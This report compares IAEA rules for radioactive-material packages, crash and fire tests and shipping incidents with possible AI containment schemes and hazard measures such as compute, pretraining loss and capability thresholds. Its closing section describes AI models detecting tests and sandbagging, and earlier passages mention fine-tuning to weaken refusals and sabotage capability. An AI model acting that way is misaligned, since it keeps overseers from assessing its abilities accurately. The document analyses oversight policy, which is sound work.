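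**Criticality.** Whether a chain reaction can start depends on the mass, shape and enrichment of the fissile material, and on the materials around it. The NAC-LWT's criticality safety index is 0 for one common type of research reactor fuel, 5 for fuel assemblies from a boiling-water reactor and 100 for assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor.

The criticality safety index limits how many packages may travel together. An index of 100 means the designer has shown only that a single damaged cask would be safe, so the cask must travel alone in its vehicle.

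If the designer of a package for fissile material does not know the material's enrichment, density or arrangement, paragraph 676 of the IAEA regulations requires the calculation to use whichever value makes a chain reaction most likely. A design that passes is safe for any value of the unknown property, but it may hold much less material than a design for known contents.

For spent fuel, the designer can choose either approach. Fuel generally becomes less able to sustain a chain reaction as a reactor uses it up. The designer can ignore this reduction and assume the fuel is in the most reactive state it was ever in. If the designer allows for the reduction instead, someone has to measure the fuel before shipment to confirm that the assumption was cautious enough.

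### Adding contents to a certificate

A certificate holder that wants to carry something new usually has to apply for an amendment. For example, the NAC-LWT certificate has entries for strontium fluoride that describe the capsules, allow up to 18 of one type per cask, limit their heat and set the criticality index at 0. Four drawings show how the capsules fit inside. The applicant has to analyse the new contents in the cask, but much of the evidence about the cask itself can stay the same.

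Small changes to a package's contents also need approval. Supko (2022), in *North American Member News April 2022*, describes an amendment for the Traveller, a Westinghouse package for new reactor fuel. The NRC raised the maximum enrichment of some fuel assemblies from 5% to 6%, and of loose rods from 5% to 7%. It also added accident-tolerant fuels, which are meant to withstand a loss of cooling for longer. The amendment included revised structural and criticality evaluations. Raising enrichment by one percentage point changes the calculation of whether a chain reaction could start, even though the 9-metre drop test stays the same.

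The NRC has reissued the NAC-LWT certificate many times, and by Revision 63 it was 32 pages long. The latest version, Revision 77, only consolidated the paperwork and left the authorised contents unchanged.

For international shipments, the cask also needs the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Competent Authority Certification for a Type B(U)F Fissile Radioactive Materials Package Design*. The department takes the list of contents from the NRC certificate, and in February 2025 it issued a new version to endorse the NRC's Revision 76. Because the cask carries fissile material, the other countries on the route must also approve it, which they can do by endorsing the original certificate. New contents may therefore need approval from several authorities before they can be shipped internationally.

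### Packagings that outlast the rules

A drop test shows whether the packaging breaks, and the result does not depend on how harmful the IAEA considers the material inside. So when the IAEA revises A2, the rules usually let owners keep their packaging and change how much they put in it.

In a country that has adopted the 2025 Edition, a Type A box that met the 2018 Edition may still carry lead-212 up to the 2018 limit of 0.2 TBq until 31 December 2035. After that, the limit falls to 0.0009 TBq, less than a two-hundredth as much, but the box may stay in service with the same test results.

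Paragraphs 819 to 821B set out how long older packagings can last:

| Edition the packaging meets | Designs that need no certificate | Designs that need a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, including the 1990 amendments | Usable until the end of 2035 if made by the end of 2003 | Usable if every country on the route approves; no new manufacture |
| 1996 to 2012 | No end date if made by the end of 2025 | Every country on the route must approve from 2026; no new manufacture after 2028 |
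| 2018 | No end date if made by the end of 2035 | Every country on the route must approve from 2036; no new manufacture after 2035 |

Owners must also follow the current operating rules for the packages, and most older packagings must meet the current requirements for management systems. Uranium hexafluoride package designs from the 1985 editions that need no certificate cannot use this route.

An older Type B(U) design eventually needs approval in more than one country, and its certificate must list the current requirements it does not meet. Each country on the route can then see the gaps and decide whether to accept them, and owners do not have to scrap expensive casks whenever the IAEA publishes a new edition of its regulations.

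The NAC-LWT, for example, can benefit because the Department of Transportation certified it against the 2012 Edition. Under the 2025 Edition, manufacturers could not start building more casks to that approval after 2028, but existing casks could stay in use. The United States has its own version of this policy. According to FindLaw's copy of the federal rules, certain packages with approvals marked "–85" may remain in use if the manufacturer finished making them by the end of 2006.

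Type B packages are less independent of their contents than Type A packages. Their leak limits are multiples of A2, so a lower A2 also reduces the leak, in becquerels, that a new design may allow. The designer may then need a tighter seal or a smaller load. For every package type, the transitional rules protect only the packaging and do not let an owner load a material that the design never covered.

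### Shipments that fit no category

Some shipments cannot meet the ordinary rules. For example, a package with a surface dose rate above 2 mSv per hour cannot normally travel by air. The consignor of such a shipment can apply for a special arrangement, which covers either one consignment or a planned series.

To ship under a special arrangement, the consignor has to explain which requirements the shipment cannot meet and why, and show that other measures will make it at least as safe as a shipment that meets them all. These measures might include a fixed route or extra controls during loading. Every country on the route has to approve the arrangement. The certificate specifies both the contents and the compensating measures, so this form of approval is the most closely tied to a particular load.

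The IAEA can also fill a gap by changing the rules, though this may take decades. In February 1994 Pierre Malésys, the WNTI consultant, gave a talk about waste that was dilute enough for an industrial package but gave off too much radiation when unshielded. He argued then for applying the existing rules differently, but by his account that did not succeed, and the industry found other ways to move the waste. The 2025 Edition provides for it with the new Type B(M) requirements for dilute material and contaminated objects. WNTI had wanted a different solution but considers this one acceptable.

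### What an AI scheme could borrow

A pre-certified containment tier is a standard of AI containment that an authority approves before anyone knows which model will be contained. The transport rules have no exact equivalent. A Type A package can carry a range of contents up to a limit, but no authority has approved its design. An authority does approve Type B packages, but only for the contents listed on the certificate.

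An AI scheme could use test conditions that are fixed in advance and do not vary with the model, like those for Type A and Type B packages. It could also set a hazard ceiling, as for Type A, and allow any model below it into a containment system that had passed the tests. It could require review by an outside authority before first use, as for Type B. Developers would still need to check each model before loading it, as consignors do under paragraph 502.

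For models above the ceiling, the Type B certificate is the closer precedent. An authority could approve a containment system for a described range of models, and the developer would apply for an amendment before running anything outside that range. The tests could still be fixed in advance, but the approval would depend on the model.

The transitional rules also suggest that if researchers found an ability to be more dangerous than they had thought, the authority could lower the contents limit for existing containment systems without repeating every test. Like the Type A approach, this would need a measure of hazard that applies to any model, as A2 applies to any radionuclide.

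## How packages have performed in crash tests, risk studies and real shipments

Approving a container against fixed tests makes sense only if the tests are severe enough for the accidents that happen later. Engineers have checked the Type B tests by crashing casks (heavy packages for spent fuel) into walls and trains, and by modelling how casks would have fared in past accidents. The results are reassuring about crashes but less so about very long fires. However, two of the more serious shipping incidents of the early 2000s happened without an accident. In one, someone left out a piece of shielding, and in the other, containers inside the package came open.

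### Crashing casks into walls and trains

In 1975, engineers at Sandia Laboratories, a US government research centre in New Mexico, dropped an obsolete 3-tonne cask from a helicopter 610 metres above hard prairie. *Crash Testing of Nuclear Fuel Shipping Containers* (Jefferson and Yoshimura, 1977) reports that it landed at 396 km/h, buried itself 2.4 metres deep and showed no measurable deformation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory dropped an identical cask 9 metres onto an unyielding target. That cask landed at about an eighth of the speed but was damaged more. Its lead shielding slumped and welds in its outer shell failed, although it would still have held its contents. The hardness of the target therefore affected the damage more than the speed of impact did.

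Sandia then crashed casks along with the vehicles that carried them. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) did the same in 1984. The table combines Jefferson and Yoshimura's figures with those in the US National Academies' *Going the Distance?* (2006), a review of spent fuel transport by an independent scientific committee.

| Test | Cask | Collision | Damage and leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
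| Sandia, January 1977 | 20.5-tonne truck cask | Truck hit a concrete barrier at 98 km/h | Superficial damage; no leak |
| Sandia, March 1977 | The same cask | Truck hit the barrier at 135 km/h | Front end bulged; about 100 ml of water seeped out |
| Sandia, April 1977 | 23-tonne truck cask | 109-tonne locomotive hit the cask at 131 km/h | Two dents 26 mm deep; small leak at the lid seal |
| Sandia, September 1977 | Rail cask of more than 60 tonnes | Railcar hit the barrier at 131 km/h | Damaged cooling fins; no leak |
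| CEGB, July 1984 | 48-tonne rail flask | 140-tonne locomotive hit the flask at 160 km/h | Superficial damage; about half a litre of water lost |

Sandia's barrier was 626 tonnes of reinforced concrete with more than 1,500 tonnes of earth behind it, far more solid than most things a truck could hit. In the slower truck crash, the tractor and trailer crumpled and roughly halved the cask's speed before it reached the wall. In the faster crash, they absorbed proportionately less of the impact, and the cask was shortened by about 6 centimetres. Water seeped from its lid at two drops a minute, then stopped. The casks held unirradiated fuel. Some of the fuel pins buckled in the faster crash, but the metal tubes around the fuel did not break.

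Sandia mainly wanted to find out whether engineers could predict this damage. Before the crashes, its staff ran computer simulations and crashed one-eighth-scale models. The predictions were good, and included the possibility that a little fluid would seep out in the faster truck crash. This is useful evidence because designers seeking a certificate rely heavily on calculations and scale models.

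Sandia used out-of-service casks because a new one cost between $500,000 and $3.5 million. It fitted the truck cask with balsa-wood impact limiters, which crush to absorb energy. The crashes are therefore better evidence for the prediction method than for any particular modern design.

### The rail cask in the fire

After the railcar crash, Sandia tested the same cask in a fire. *High-speed impact and fire test of a spent fuel rail cask system*, a summary of the work, reports that the fire had twice the radiant heat of the regulatory test and lasted three times as long, and that the cask's structure did not degrade.

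A fuller account, *Environmental impact of accidents involving radioactive material shipping systems*, reports that the cask survived 90 minutes in the flames, but about ten minutes later its outer shell cracked and some of the lead shielding escaped. Sandia blamed poor quality control during manufacture in the early 1960s and argued that current standards would prevent such a fault. The cask had already lasted three times as long as the rules require, so the result does not count against the design test. However, it shows that a manufacturing defect can go unnoticed through years of service and a 131 km/h crash.

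### The British train crash

On 17 July 1984, the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) drove a locomotive and three coaches into a flask on live television. A four-year programme costing £4 million ended with this public crash. The CEGB's handout for the event, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), describes the crash as a demonstration of the board's confidence in transporting spent fuel.

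The engineers found from model tests that a train hitting a derailed flask would damage the lid closure more than a 20-metre fall or a collision with a bridge or tunnel entrance. They therefore laid the wagon on its side across the track so that the locomotive's front coupler would strike the joint between the lid and the body. The collision threw the flask about 55 metres.

*Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) compares the forces in the train crash with those in a 9-metre drop that the CEGB had carried out on the same flask four months earlier. The peak force was 29 meganewtons in the crash and 75 in the drop. The flask also lost more water in the drop, a few litres in a spray that lasted about 20 milliseconds. The CEGB calculated that even this leak would have released less than 5% of the radioactivity that the IAEA allows after the accident tests. The estimate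 of half a litre lost in the train crash is uncertain because engineers inferred it from a pressure change that their gauge could barely detect.

The National Academies conclude that the 9-metre drop is a more severe mechanical test than any of these crashes. The measurements support this for the British crash, but the conclusion is less obvious for Sandia's faster truck crash. Jefferson and Yoshimura's model predicted that the cask would hit the wall at about 105 km/h, more than twice the speed of the drop test and with nearly five times the energy, though the crushed trailer and the impact limiter would have reduced the force on the cask. The cask's permanent bulge also suggests a very severe impact. The cask leaked only slightly, which is reassuring whichever test was harsher.

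### Why nobody has crashed a modern cask for the NRC

In 1999 the NRC began planning new full-scale tests, partly because many people who attended its public meetings did not find the regulatory tests convincing. By 2005 the commissioners had approved a test that would put a currently certified rail cask through a 96 km/h train collision and then a half-hour fire. According to *Full Scale Accident Testing in Support of Spent Nuclear Fuel Transportation*, the work stopped, partly because of the cost.

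Some critics wanted the NRC to go further and test a cask to destruction, to find out how much it could withstand. The State of Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its spent fuel, asked the NRC to study the costs and benefits of doing this to a randomly chosen production cask. The National Academies advised against making such tests compulsory. Each test would cover only one of many possible ways to load a cask, would probably use forces far beyond any real accident, and might destroy an expensive cask. They also pointed out that a cask starts to leak well before it is destroyed, so a test to destruction could miss that more important threshold.

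This is a good argument against testing every design to destruction, but a weaker one against a few tests that increase the load until the seals start to leak. Those tests would directly check the IAEA's expectation that packages fail gradually. Without them, the evidence comes mostly from computer models.

### Estimating the chance of a release

The NRC has published a series of studies that combine accident statistics with models of how a cask would respond. For the first study, in 1977, the analysts had little data and relied on engineering judgement. They divided accidents into eight levels of severity and assumed that the worst four would release everything in the cask that could get out. Even so, the NRC judged the risk acceptable.

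The Modal Study of 1987 was the first to compare real accidents systematically with the regulatory tests. Its analysts used records of truck and train accidents to estimate how often vehicles hit objects of different hardness, at what speeds, and how often a fire followed. They then calculated the effect on a typical truck cask and a typical rail cask. About 99.4% of truck accidents and 99.7% of rail accidents were no more severe than the tests. For the rest, the analysts used more detailed models and found that releases would exceed the regulatory limits in less than 0.001% of truck accidents and 0.012% of rail accidents. The computer programs could not handle the most extreme cases, so the analysts extrapolated from less severe ones.

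In NUREG/CR-6672, a study from 2000, Sandia modelled four generic casks hitting an unyielding surface at up to 192 km/h, with the very pessimistic assumption that the impact limiters had already been crushed flat. No impact broke through the body of a cask, so any leak would have to be through the lid seals. Rail casks could start to leak at about 96 km/h if they landed at a bad angle, while truck casks could leak only at 192 km/h. The study estimated that more than 99.99% of accidents would lead to no release.

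The latest study in the series is the NRC's *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (NUREG-2125), published in 2014. It replaced the generic casks with three designs that the NRC had certified. For a typical rail shipment in a lead-shielded cask, it estimated that:

- about one trip in 1,000 would involve an accident;
- about one accident in 2,000 would be more severe than the regulatory tests;
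- about three in a million of those severe accidents would release material or damage the gamma shielding.

Multiplying the last two figures gives one or two chances in a billion for each accident. In the accidents the NRC modelled, the only releases came from a lead-shielded rail cask carrying fuel without a welded inner canister, after an exceptionally violent impact. The truck cask released nothing.

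### How far to trust one in a billion

The casks and the rules barely changed between 1977 and 2014, so the risk estimates fell because the modelling improved, not because transport became safer. *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (Ammerman, Weiner and colleagues, 2013) explains that the early studies used deliberately pessimistic assumptions where they lacked data, and later ones replaced these with detailed calculations.

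Estimates of the worst accident vary more between studies. The estimated total dose to everyone exposed was 110 person-sieverts in 1977, about 9,000 in 2000 and 2.2 in 2014. Ammerman and colleagues attribute the last drop to using the fuel the cask is certified to carry, a smaller estimated release and a better model of how the material spreads. Still, the last two estimates differ by a factor of about 4,000, so neither deserves much confidence on its own.

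The 2.2 person-Sv is also an average for a whole population. The NRC calculated that someone who stayed for ten hours where the released material was most concentrated would receive 1.6 Sv, which it notes would not kill them within two months. But that dose is 32 times the 50 mSv on which A1 and A2 are based, so the worst modelled accident would be much more serious for a bystander than the broken Type A package that the Q system assumes.

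Shipping experience cannot confirm such a low probability, so confidence in it has to come from the crash tests and the models. By 2000 the United States had completed more than 1,000 spent fuel shipments, and other countries many thousands. At one accident per 1,000 trips, the American record would contain only one or two accidents of any severity. A good safety record over that many trips is consistent with a release in one accident in a billion or in one in a hundred.

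The NRC also compared accidents with the radiation that passes through intact shielding on every trip. For the same rail shipment, workers and people along the route would together receive about 2.3 person-mSv if nothing went wrong. Accidents that only stopped the train for ten hours would add an average of 0.085 person-mSv. Releases, weighted by their probability, would add less than a billionth of that. Nearly all the expected dose therefore comes from external radiation, which depends on the shielding staying in place.

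### Fires that outlast the test

The strongest criticism of the Type B tests concerns fire. The regulatory test lasts 30 minutes at 800°C, and some real fires have been hotter or have burned for days. In December 1984, a train carrying petrol derailed in the Summit Tunnel near Manchester, and the fire lasted about four days. A British government analysis found that conditions in the tunnel were more severe than the test, and that the seals of a spent fuel package might have failed there. The Modal Study reached a similar conclusion about a 1982 derailment in Livingston, Louisiana, where plastics and petroleum products burned for several days. Whether a cask would have released too much radioactive material depended on its position in the train.

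Neither train was carrying spent fuel. Sandia's analysts also reconstructed 12 other severe accidents, including several that Nevada had suggested might breach a cask. They judged that none would have caused the seals to fail, although a 1989 fire in Freeland, Michigan, might have exceeded the 30-minute test.

The fire that received the most attention was in Baltimore's Howard Street tunnel in July 2001. A freight train derailed, and a tank car spilled more than 100,000 litres of tripropylene, a flammable liquid. Government fire scientists estimated that the flames peaked at about 1,000°C and that the layer of hot gas near the fire averaged about 500°C. The liquid burned for between 3 and 12 hours.

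NRC staff modelled a rail cask in this fire at two distances. At 20 metres, the separation that US rules would have required, the metal tubes around the fuel took more than six days to reach their temperature limit of 570°C. At 5 metres, they took 37 hours. The staff assumed that the fire stayed at its hottest for 150 hours, at least 12 times as long as the liquid actually burned. They concluded that the cask would have released nothing.

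Marvin Resnikoff, a consultant, objected that the model was two-dimensional and left out the bolts and seals of the outer lid. The National Academies agreed that more detail would have been informative but thought it unlikely to change the result, because this cask had a welded inner canister that stayed intact. That reply is fair for this cask, but many casks have no such canister.

In a draft analysis, the NRC modelled a seven-hour version of the Baltimore fire 20 metres from two casks, the NAC-LWT truck cask, whose certificate lists 23 kinds of contents, and a rail cask without a canister. The seals of both became hotter than their rated temperature, so radioactive material could escape. The NRC estimated that the release would be less than one A2 and would consist of radioactive deposits from the outside of the fuel rods, since the rods would stay intact. That is within the Type B accident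 limit, but the cask would no longer be sealed.

The calculations from 2000 show how much the margin depends on the cask and the temperature. Sandia estimated how long a fire surrounding each of its generic casks would take to heat the rubber-like seals to 350°C, when they start to degrade quickly:

| Temperature of the fire | Quickest cask to reach 350°C (a truck cask) | Slowest cask (a rail cask) |
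|---|---|---|
| 800°C | Just over 1 hour | Almost 2.5 hours |
| 1,000°C | About 36 minutes | About 1 hour 24 minutes |

All of these times are longer than the test's 30 minutes, but the truck cask's time in the hotter fire is only six minutes longer.

The National Academies concluded in 2006 that the IAEA's tests cover most credible accidents, with the possible exception of very long fires that surround the package. They recommended more analysis of such fires and preferred changing operations to changing the test, because keeping spent fuel away from large quantities of flammable liquid would be cheaper than redesigning casks. After the Summit Tunnel fire, Britain had already forbidden trains carrying spent fuel and trains carrying flammable cargo to pass each other in tunnels.

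The NRC responded with a series of studies based on the most severe historical road and rail fires. In its 2014 assessment, it also modelled rail casks in a three-hour fire and a truck cask in a one-hour fire, about as long as the fuel from one road tanker would last. No seal failed in any of them. The NRC says its rail fires cover all the fires that happen in rail accidents. This is hard to reconcile with fires that burned for days, unless one accepts the IAEA's argument that a long fire rarely surrounds one package the whole time. That argument is reasonable for a fire in the open but less convincing for one in a tunnel, where the walls hold in the heat and firefighters may not be able to get close.

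The 30-minute test therefore does not cover every possible fire. Protection against the others comes partly from separating dangerous cargoes, which works only if the people who plan and dispatch the trains follow the separation rules.

### Mistakes that a drop test cannot catch

The NRC's estimates assume that the shipper has followed the agency's regulations, loaded the right contents, fitted all the shielding and closed the lid properly. Two incidents in the winter of 2001–02 show what can happen otherwise.

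On 11 March 2002, the British company AEA Technology moved a cobalt-60 source from an old radiotherapy machine about 210 kilometres by road, from Cookridge Hospital in Leeds to Sellafield. Someone had left a shielding plug out of the bottom of the container, so a narrow beam of gamma rays shone straight down into the road for the whole trip. No one is known to have been injured, but if the lorry had overturned, the beam could have pointed at the driver, rescuers or passers-by. In 2006 a court fined the company £250,000.

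The source stayed inside the container, so the shielding failed rather than the containment, and a stronger container would not have helped. Measuring the dose rate on every side, including the underside, before departure would have revealed the beam.

The other shipment left Sweden at the end of December 2001. The nuclear company Studsvik was sending iridium-192, which industry uses to inspect welds, to a customer in Louisiana. The package travelled by air through Paris and Memphis. When it arrived on 2 January 2002, the customer found radiation levels far above the limit. Small containers inside the package had come open, and some of the iridium had moved to a place with less shielding. Cargo workers in Europe and the United States had already handled the package without knowing that it was dangerous.

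A measurement before departure may not catch this kind of problem, because a closure can pass inspection and then work loose on the journey. The design rules guard against this, but whoever closes the package still has to tighten the closure properly each time.

### Type A packages in accidents

A severe accident may break open a Type A package, so an accident record for these packages should be judged by the doses people receive as well as by how many packages break.

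On 16 December 1991 in Springfield, Massachusetts, a car going the wrong way on a motorway hit a lorry carrying 24 assemblies of fresh nuclear fuel, which the National Academies list among typical Type A contents. The lorry caught fire and burned for about three hours. The fire destroyed the lorry, but the fuel assemblies stayed intact and released no radioactive material.

This result is weak evidence of how an ordinary Type A box of hospital isotopes would perform. Fresh fuel is a solid ceramic sealed in metal tubes, which hold it together even if the package burns. A glass vial in a cardboard box would probably have broken, and the limit on its contents would then have been the main protection.

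### Designs and the people who use them

The crash tests and models give good reason to trust Type B designs in almost any collision. They also support the use of fixed tests, since a 9-metre drop onto a hard target was harsher than a train crash. The evidence on long fires is less complete, and that risk can be reduced partly by controlling what travels near the packages.

This section has much less evidence about how often people misuse a good design. The one-in-a-billion estimate excludes such mistakes, which could easily account for most of the real risk. If one package in a million left with a missing plug or a loose closure, that would be about 20 of the 20 million packages shipped worldwide each year. Most would carry too little to cause serious harm, but a strong gamma source can injure someone without any crash or leak. Approving the design cannot prevent this, so someone has to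 check each package before it leaves.

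## Whether AI has a hazard measure that could do the work of A1 and A2

Whoever checks a package before it leaves needs a limit to compare its contents with. For radioactive material, that limit is A1 or A2. An AI containment scheme that accepted any model below a hazard ceiling would need an equivalent. A2 sets a high standard, because it provides five things:

- One harm endpoint. The A2 values of all radionuclides come from the same dose criteria for the same imagined bystander.
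- A value known before shipment. The consignor looks up A2 in a table and works out the activity before loading the package.
- A rule for mixtures. The consignor divides each activity by its limit and adds the fractions.
- Predictable change. A 0.5 TBq cobalt-60 source is too strong for a Type A package today, but in 21 months it will have decayed to just under the 0.4 TBq limit.
- A cautious default. If nobody knows which radionuclides are present, the consignor uses a limit low enough for almost anything.

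Legislators mostly classify AI models by how much computation was used to train them, while AI companies mostly classify them by what they can do. Some researchers would prefer to start from the probability and severity of harm.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, although the developer can argue otherwise.

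Compute does well on one of the five tests, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, counting only those active at any one time, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters and learned from about 60 tokens per active parameter. That makes 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, below the California threshold. Training on twice as much text would put the model above the threshold.

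Outsiders know much less about a model's training compute than its developer does, because most AI companies keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. Nesov first guessed 3 × 10²⁶, about four times his later estimate, and lowered it only after Anthropic released new information.

The new information also showed that training compute is a poor measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations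 in any training run.

Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. A threshold could still work if the most dangerous abilities take more than 10²⁶ operations to produce. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient. Another developer would now need 10²⁶ operations to match it. This argument supports compute thresholds only temporarily, because any further gain in efficiency would bring an equally capable model below the threshold.

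Legislators could lower the training-compute threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, so the proposal does not look self-serving. But legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, whereas the IAEA left its A2 values almost unchanged for nearly 30 years.

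Compute can be added up within one model, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but adding it across models does not give a useful total. Nothing suggests that two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each are together as dangerous as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as intended.

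In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心's summary of his case, loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. A developer would therefore know a model's loss fairly early, though not as early as its compute.

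Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts, support his objection. The capability score combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
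| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The two companies' losses cannot be compared either, because OpenAI measures its loss on its own code.

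Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could adjust the end of pretraining to raise the measured loss without making the finished product much weaker. A company might also pretrain a smaller model and use much more reinforcement learning, which could make the model less safe if the rewards were badly designed. A2 does not have this weakness, because a consignor cannot change how much harm a becquerel of americium does.

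### Capability thresholds

AI companies' own policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which relate more directly to harm than compute or loss do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists these thresholds among the features that 12 such policies share.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could:

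- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage;
- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, in a setting where people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets;
- automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, starting with AI research itself.

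OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could create new ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels trigger an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level.

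Unlike compute, these thresholds specify a kind of harm. But a developer can apply them only to a model that already exists, and may not know in advance which tests will determine whether the model reaches them. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about those tests. In 2024 it stopped specifying them beforehand, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of the tests either.

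Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

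In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had probably already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on its investigation of Anthropic, relied on the public version of METR's findings.

Most of the evidence behind the disagreement is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. By contrast, anyone with the ICRP's data and a description of the Q system can recalculate an A2 value.

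### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is the nearest thing AI has to a common unit of ability. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon for largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

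Working time gives different tasks a common scale, as A2 does for different radionuclides, but it measures difficulty rather than harm. A 27-hour accounting job and a 27-hour step towards a biological weapon would count the same. Success at one kind of task also does not guarantee success at another. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

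The estimates can also be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests at the time had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR has since added harder ones.

Testing models on more tasks will not solve the problem of adding hazards together. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI ability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. On some tasks, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally matters more than any later gain.

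The sum of fractions works only if hazard is proportional to amount. Half of A2 gives half the dose, so half the A2 of one radionuclide plus half the A2 of another uses the full allowance. Nobody can say what half of Anthropic's biological weapons threshold would be. Developers often run several models together, and a model that is good at planning and another that is good at laboratory methods might each fall below the threshold but exceed it together. The only reliable way to find out is to test the combination.

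### How a model's abilities change after testing

Users and developers keep finding ways to make a model more capable without changing its weights. One way is to give it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. A model that could only describe a cyberattack might then be able to carry it out.

Another is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples. This can teach it a specialist skill or weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights, even a stolen one, can do it if they have enough computing power.

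Better prompting and repeated attempts also help. Suppose a model completes a task in 5% of attempts and its user can recognise a correct result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, although an evaluator who scored single attempts would have recorded 5%.

Anthropic has tried several ways to allow for this. An early version of its policy included a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. In 2024 the company dropped the fixed figure, explaining that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine the right size. It would instead reassess its models after six months of such improvements, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that allows for better algorithms. Its 2026 policy requires a risk report on its models every three to six months.

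A developer can limit some of these changes on its own computers by controlling which tools a model has and who may fine-tune it, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. A classification meant to cover theft therefore has to anticipate what someone else might do with the model years later, using methods not yet invented.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring cobalt-60 does not change its decay rate, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. It could act more cautiously than in normal use, or deliberately perform badly to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks for which it is developing better evaluations, and Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

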